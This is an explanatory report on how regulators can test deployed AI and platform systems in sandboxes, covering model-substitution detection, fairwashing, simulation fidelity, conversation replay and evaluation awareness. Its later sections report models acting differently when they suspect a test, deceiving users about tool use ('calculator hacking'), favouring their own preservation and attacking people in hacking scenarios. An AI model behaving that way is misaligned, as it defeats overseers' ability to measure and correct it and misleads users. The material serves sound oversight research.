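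Nobody could check most of these 37 cases, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for prompts at which a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two first tokens, so that even a tiny change to the model makes it choose the same one every time. If the model hasn't changed, three samples of an evenly balanced prompt will still all give the same token a quarter of the time. The researchers used several prompts because this would happen on all of five such prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

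The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The balanced prompts rarely work on another model, so an investigator has to find new ones after a big change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using the same prompts for every endpoint. A regulator could use any of these methods to decide when to repeat a more expensive test.

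### Comparing the regulator's interface with the public one

The same principle applies to ranking and recruitment systems, which don't write text. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees only an interface built for audits cannot detect a substitute system that passes the fairness test. More queries to the same interface do not help. The auditor needs a second source that the company does not control, such as the website ordinary users see.

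The two sources rarely contain the same information. A recruitment system's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public form accepts only a CV. The auditor could infer gender from first names, which was correct for 94.2% of people in the paper's data. Because some of these inferences would be wrong, even an honest company would show some mismatches. In 127 comparisons, the auditor should expect about seven mismatches from an honest company, and would see more than 12 only about 3% of the time.

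In the paper's simulation, the public system accepted women at 24% of the rate for men, while the version on the audit interface passed the usual 80% threshold. With 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected the substitution 70% of the time. The researchers had no access to a real company's audit interface, so a live investigation may do worse.

The auditor also has to measure the name method's error rate independently, because a company that supplies this figure could exaggerate it until any number of mismatches looks normal. The comparison also fails if the company recognises the auditor on its public website, as Uber did with officials.

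Official interfaces sometimes differ from public ones. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what users see on TikTok and Instagram with what approved researchers can retrieve, and found the researchers' data substantially incomplete and systematically biased. This may reflect poor design more than an attempt to deceive, but it is still a good reason not to treat an official interface as an accurate copy of the service.

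### When there is no single deployed system

Personalisation complicates all these comparisons. In the marketplace example, an investigator might run the same 200 searches on the public website and in the sandbox and get different results for 30 of them, but two ordinary shoppers' results might differ just as often. The investigator should first measure how much results vary between ordinary accounts, and treat only a larger difference as evidence that the sandbox doesn't match the public website.

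Large services also run several configurations at once. A company with three model versions, four system prompts, two filter settings and five experimental groups could have 120 combinations in use, and a sandbox copy reproduces only one of them. Routing software assigns each customer to a combination, and the company may not notice when the routing goes wrong. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

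A version record for each request would settle most of these questions. It could contain:

- the time and an identifier that also appears on the customer's answer
- hashes of the model, system prompt and filters
- the settings and any experimental group
- the reason the routing software chose that version

With such records, a regulator could select 1,000 real answers at random, look up the version that produced each one and ask for those versions in the sandbox. It could also see how many customers used each version and when the company replaced it. In the 2020 election study, similar records would have shown which ranking algorithm each group had each day.

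The company would still write these records itself. The regulator can test them by making its own purchases or requests through ordinary accounts, then checking that the records list the right time and a version that fits the answer. A chain of hashes like the one in KNOX would prevent later edits, but it cannot reveal an entry that was false when the company wrote it. To detect false entries, the regulator needs signed attestations or a statistical comparison with the stored version.

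## Does behaviour in a simulation predict behaviour in live use?

Even the exact system that customers use may behave differently in the sandbox, because the sandbox only imitates the shoppers, advertisers, rival sellers and other software that surround the live system. Fidelity, or how closely simulated behaviour matches live behaviour, also depends on the question. An investigator can find out which product comes first in 1,000 stored searches without any shoppers, but needs real shoppers or a good imitation of them to find out what people would buy if the ranking changed.

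### Where the errors come from

Many simulations now use language models to imitate people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites imitations of more than 2,000 people, built from their answers to over 500 questions. The imitations predicted withheld answers with an average accuracy of 72%, or 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. The paper warns that such evidence comes from a narrow set of known surveys and experiments, which may overlap with the model's training data. Random errors largely cancel out in a big sample, but errors that all the imitations share remain, such as being slightly more patient than real shoppers.

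A sandbox may also cut the system off from services it normally works with. *The reality gap*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, points out that a platform's ranking algorithms constantly interact with advertising auctions, pricing models and users' reactions. Suppose an investigator removes the marketplace's ownership bonus in a sandbox that contains last month's advertising bids. Independent sellers will move up the rankings, but the sandbox can't show that some of them would then bid less for advertising, or that the marketplace might raise its fees.

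Feedback over time can make a small effect much larger. A product that ranks higher sells more, and those sales raise its rank further if the ranker uses sales history. Suppose that removing the bonus immediately raises independent sellers' share of first places by 4 percentage points, and that each week's gain leads to a further gain half as large the next week. The total gain is 4 + 2 + 1 + ... = 8 points, but a sandbox with frozen sales histories would show only the first 4. Feedback can also shrink an effect, as when colluding pricing algorithms stopped colluding once they faced unfamiliar rivals.

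A simulation can also leave out rare cases. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. An investigator can add more of the risky cases, but then has to adjust the result for how rare they are in live use. For example, if a type of request makes up half the test but only 1 in 10,000 live requests, and the system fails on 10% of them, that type causes a failure in about 1 in 100,000 live requests.

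### Facebook builds a platform for bots

Facebook has run simulated users on its real software, which avoids much of the problem if companies object that they cannot build a realistic copy of a large platform. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, WW, which runs on several hundred million lines of the platform's own code. Facebook (2020) said the method could handle interactions between thousands or even millions of bots.

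The bots send messages and friend requests to one another through the same back-end code as real users, while privacy controls keep them away from real accounts. They call Facebook's internal software directly instead of clicking on a screen. To study scams, for example, engineers reward one bot for finding suitable victims and have other bots follow rules that imitate the victims. A layer between the bots and the platform controls what the bots can see and do. This layer is a convenient place to introduce a perturbation, because engineers can change it to test a new privacy restriction without rewriting the platform.

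Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish "platform realism", the use of the real platform, from "end user realism", the faithful imitation of people. WW has much more platform realism than end user realism, which is enough for some purposes. For example, to detect certain faults in Facebook's Messenger service, the bots only had to message one another regularly so that engineers could notice a drop in messages. Simulating scams is much harder because the simulated victims must respond as people do. Running the simulation faster than real time can also cause errors that would not happen on the live platform.

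Facebook described the project as research-only in July 2020, but *Automated Testing as Production Simulation*, the abstract of a 2022 talk, reports that Meta had deployed the approach. Ahlgren and colleagues listed predicting real-world results and establishing causes among the open problems. A year later, *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins* still treated checking WW's results as a research challenge. Facebook's work is therefore good evidence against a large company's claim that it cannot simulate its platform, but it does not show that such a simulation can predict how the public will react.

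### Do the same factors predict the outcome?

Oxera considers a perfect copy of a digital platform disproportionate and often technically impossible, especially when an investigation has a deadline. It proposes measuring how far the sandbox departs from the live system instead. Analysts would fit one statistical model to the live rankings and another to the sandbox rankings, then use feature importance analysis to calculate how strongly factors such as price, seller reputation and platform ownership predict a high position in each.

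In Oxera's hypothetical example, ownership has an importance of 0.35 in the live market but only 0.05 in the sandbox. This gap suggests the sandbox is missing something, perhaps because the company supplied heavily aggregated data. Oxera argues that both sides can have more confidence in the sandbox if the main factors match. It also recommends separate comparisons for very competitive product categories and for combinations of factors, such as ownership and a promotion.

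The method is inexpensive and does not require anyone to experiment on shoppers. But the sandbox and the live system can have matching importance scores and still respond differently to a change. In the earlier marketplace example, the sandbox's inputs and rankings are identical to the live ones before the investigator changes anything, so every importance score matches. Flipping the ownership flag then lowers the marketplace's share of first places by 21 percentage points in the sandbox, but would lower it by 29 points in a live system that also recalculated the delivery scores.

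Different scores can also be a false alarm, because importance depends on how much a factor varies in the data. Suppose that analysts define importance as the share of the variation in rankings that a factor explains. If half of the live products belong to the marketplace, the variance of the ownership flag is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the sandbox sample contains only 2.5% of such products, the variance is 0.025 × 0.975, or about 0.024. With the same ranking rule and the same variation from all other factors, the importance of ownership would drop from 0.35 to:

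(0.35 × 0.024 / 0.25) / (0.35 × 0.024 / 0.25 + 0.65) ≈ 0.05

Oxera's two figures could therefore come from a sandbox that treats ownership exactly as the live system does but runs on an unrepresentative sample of products. Analysts should at least use the same method and similar samples for the sandbox and the live system. In the Trivago case, two experts used different methods on the same algorithm and estimated the importance of room price at about 1% and about 50%.

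### Repeating a past live experiment

A better check is whether the sandbox reproduces the result of a live experiment, because this compares how the sandbox and the live system respond to a change. Large online companies run many such experiments and usually keep the results.

Suppose the marketplace once hid the ownership flag from the ranker for some of its shoppers, and its own products' share of purchases fell from 40% to 34%. The investigator would load the version and data from just before the experiment, hide the flag in the sandbox and record the predicted fall before seeing the real one. With 10,000 purchases in each group, the real fall of 6 points has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. A predicted fall of 5 points would be consistent with that result, but a predicted fall of 1 point would mean the simulated shoppers react much too weakly, even if every importance score matches.

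The two sides should agree on what counts as a match before they run the test. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) gives a procedure for simulated computer networks that would also work here:

1. Choose the measurements that matter and the acceptable error for each.
2. Run the same test on the real system and the simulation under comparable conditions.
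3. Decide in advance which failed runs to exclude, and apply the rule to both.
4. Use one script for all the measurements and keep the raw results.
5. Compare the full spread of results, and report whether each is within the agreed error.

The second step has to change for a past experiment. The live half is already over, so the sandbox has to recreate the conditions under which it ran.

The test data should also be new to the simulation. *TeleTwin* (2026) fits a simulation of the messaging service Telegram to one period and tests it on the next three months. The test period included a sudden shock on 13 June 2025, when the real number of messages about Gaza and Iran rose to about ten times its recent level. The paper separately checks whether a classifier can tell simulated posts from real ones. Both tests are useful because a simulation could produce convincing posts that spread far too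 slowly.

Past experiments have their limits. A company might hand over only the experiments that its sandbox reproduces, so the regulator should ask for a complete list and choose from it. An experiment on 5% of shoppers will not show how sellers would react to a change that applied to every shopper. Platforms also change, so a sandbox that matches an old experiment may be a poor guide to today's platform. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can replicate Meta's experiments from the 2020 US election because Facebook and Instagram are already so different. Importance scores can help by showing, with little effort, where the sandbox and the platform have diverged since the experiment.

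### Replaying real conversations with a new model

An investigator can test a chatbot without simulating users by replaying what real users wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, OpenAI counts them again in live conversations and compares the rates.

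The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. When the live rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly 54% of the time. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

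That correlation is weaker evidence of predictive accuracy than it seems, because many rates barely changed between models. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as using the replays. The replays were better mainly where rates had changed, which is where a regulator most needs a forecast. They gave the closer estimate in 8 of 11 such categories.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference from the live rate had to come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and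 without its effect the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replays generated text through different software from the live service, a mismatch OpenAI has since corrected. Any investigator with recent logs can run the same check before testing a change.

Replaying an AI agent is harder because its tools depend on files and websites that may have changed. OpenAI had a second model write the tool responses for its employees' coding sessions, then had another model pick the real session from each pair. At first, it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. When the model writing the responses also had the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance. The same information and access would also help a regulator rerun an agent after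 an incident.

Outsiders without access to a company's logs can use public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. But OpenAI's staff tested their own company's models, and outsiders cannot check the live rates.

### When a model believes it is in a simulation

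Järviniemi and colleagues explain in their investigation for AISI that simulation awareness can make a test exaggerate or understate the danger a model poses. A model that believes the people and services around it are fake may do things it would not do to real people. It may also behave better than usual if it believes someone is checking its conduct.

GPT-6 Astra's results have the first problem. On AISI's 100 invented hacking scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. AISI therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of its reruns of the July incident. It kept the model's results on the 100 scenarios, where the attacks still broke the rules of the task, but those results are weak evidence of how often the model would attack real people.

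The second problem affects Opus 5.5, which never carried out an attack. After manually reviewing the transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because the model more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. Such suspicions generally led models not to attack. Opus 5.5 may also be safer, but we can't tell from the absence of attacks if the model suspected a test.

AISI advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the setting is simulated. This is sensible, because models also say this when the setting is real. During the July attack, Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated, and some models make similar claims in ordinary use. A company that wants to dismiss a harmful result because its model called the setting simulated would have to show that the model can reliably tell real people from simulated ones.

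A model may also behave worse in a simulation than in live use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that a model may misbehave because it thinks researchers expect it to. In one of its experiments, models trained to be more sycophantic also became better at detecting signs of a test. If a simulation produces a harmful result, an investigator should therefore rerun it with instructions that give no hint of what the tester hopes to find.

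### Tests look like tests

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. They showed complete transcripts to fresh copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or ordinary use. They also searched the model's original reasoning for signs that it suspected a test.

| Measure | Live conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that the model classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
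| Reasoning that mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests |
| Reasoning about how someone might check or score the answer | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

All three rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates. The model often recognised traditional tests from simple clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

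A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem only if the sandbox causes more of it than live use does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If real customers send exam questions like those in the sandbox, the model will probably suspect a test in live use too, and the sandbox result remains representative. If an odd folder name in the sandbox makes the model suspicious, the investigator needs to change it.

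*SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control simulated robots. When the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected it was being tested, it behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes, compared with 39% otherwise. Suspicion might not have caused the whole difference, because more obviously dangerous tasks may both look like tests and make a model more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct. It decided that it was probably expected to pour, and then poured.

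Models' awareness that they are being tested seems to be growing. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about research with OpenAI, reports that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model from the same training run. According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo Research could not properly assess the alignment of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness was so strong.

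A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found that each model's internal state distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations to some extent. Yet at least 93.9% of every model's outputs showed no sign of awareness. Across prompts, the internal signal hardly corresponded to the model's written comments about being tested. The signal may partly reflect the different style of benchmark questions, so it isn't clear proof of a hidden belief. Still, searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" is evidently not enough to rule out suspicion.

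### Changing the belief from inside the model

With white-box access, an investigator can try to suppress the belief directly. A model's internal state, h, is a long list of numbers. Researchers record it for pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an evaluator, and average the differences to find a direction, v, that points towards "this is a test". During the run they subtract some of it:

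h′ = h − λv

The number λ sets the strength. This technique is called activation steering.

In 2025, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%, while Longterm Wiki gives a range of 1% to 9%. *Tim Hua's Shortform* says more cautiously that suppressing awareness "sometimes" increased misaligned responses. A regulator that saw only the original 0% result would have been too optimistic about the model.

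Other results are mixed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a version of Llama 3.3 favoured its own preservation. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested hardly changed the rate, perhaps because it rarely suspected a test anyway. Steering it towards awareness cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. This is better evidence that suspicion itself can improve behaviour than the robot study provides, because the researchers changed the model's state and kept the tasks the same. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports that suppressing awareness made Anthropic's model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

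Steering can also damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that one of their models returned empty answers at some steering strengths. They also found that steering away from awareness of being tested did not consistently reduce the signs of that awareness. An investigator who finds more misbehaviour after steering should repeat the test with a random direction of the same strength. If that causes just as much misbehaviour, the cause is probably damage to the model rather than reduced awareness of being tested.

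A simpler option is to tell the model in the prompt that the scenario is not an evaluation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this almost eliminated the marker of evaluation awareness and worked better than steering. However, the statement would be false in a regulator's test, and a more capable model might not believe it. Replaying real conversations is usually a better starting point because it removes the clues that suggest a test.

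### The weakest-link rule

An investigator may end up with excellent logs, an approximate imitation of users and no evidence at all about rare attacks. The rule from Singh and colleagues about the weakest necessary evidence is useful for such mixtures. For a claim D, the investigator lists every kind of evidence without which the argument would fail, and grades each one as absent, weak, moderate or strong. If e(d) is the grade for item d, the support for the claim can be no higher than:

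L(D) = the lowest e(d) on the list

Unclear evidence counts as absent. The result is an upper limit, not a probability that the system is safe, and the claim remains unproven even if every grade is strong.

Suppose a company says that its AI agent is safe to use with customers' real accounts because it completed its tasks in a sandbox. Singh and colleagues work through a similar claim based on two public test environments for agents. The runs could be well recorded and easy to repeat. But if the tests left out malicious instructions hidden in web pages and actions that cannot be undone, they provide only weak evidence about attacks and real consequences. There is no evidence that permission controls would limit the agent in a real account, so the claim as a whole is unsupported. Testing those controls would change this, but adding more successful runs would not. The company can still make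 the narrower claim that its agent completed the recorded tasks with the sandbox's tools.

The rule depends heavily on what goes on the list. Singh and colleagues say the investigator must derive the list from the possible harms and attacks, and may not drop an item because its grade is inconvenient. In a contested case, it would be wise to settle the list before anyone sees the results.

### How much weight should the result carry?

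It often takes less evidence to show that a system can cause harm than to show that it is safe. One well-recorded case, with the right version under realistic conditions, is enough to show that an agent can send a customer's file to a stranger, but showing that it won't takes more than a single case.

The difference can be expressed in probabilities. Suppose that a regulator initially thinks a system is equally likely to be harmful or harmless in live use. The figures below are invented:

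| Sandbox | Harmful systems that pass | Harmless systems that pass | Chance of being harmless after a pass | Chance of being harmful after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses many harms | 40% | 95% | 70% | 92% |
| Close to live use | 10% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Misses harms and creates false ones | 40% | 70% | 64% | 67% |

In the first sandbox, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. In the third, it is only slightly stronger, because the sandbox often makes harmless systems fail. A finding of harm therefore deserves more weight than a pass only if the investigator has ruled out causes such as faulty tool responses, impossible inputs or instructions that leave no proper way to finish the task.

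A well-recorded finding of harm in the sandbox should normally be enough for a regulator to preserve logs, demand an explanation or order further tests. If the risk is serious, it may also justify temporary restrictions. Whether it is enough for a fine depends on what the law prohibits. If the law bans a company from favouring its own products in rankings, rerunning stored real searches gives nearly direct evidence, because no simulated shopper affects the result. If the regulator must show how much money consumers lost, it also needs sales records or a live experiment. The company should have the chance to correct a suspected flaw in the sandbox and rerun the test while the regulator watches.

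A finding of no harm applies to the version, inputs and conditions tested. It should not outweigh live logs that show the harm happening. The regulator can make a pass more informative by first running a version with a known fault. If the sandbox test misses that fault, a pass for the current version is weak evidence. Williams and colleagues ran a similar check and found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, although this was a single and fairly common fault.

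Who caused the gaps in the sandbox also matters. If a company leaves out its advertising auction or supplies only aggregated data, a regulator shouldn't give it the benefit of the doubt those gaps create, because that would give companies a reason to build poor sandboxes. When the gaps are unavoidable and the possible harm is small, the regulator could reasonably close the case after the system passes, provided the company keeps its live records and the regulator can reopen the case if those records show a different result.
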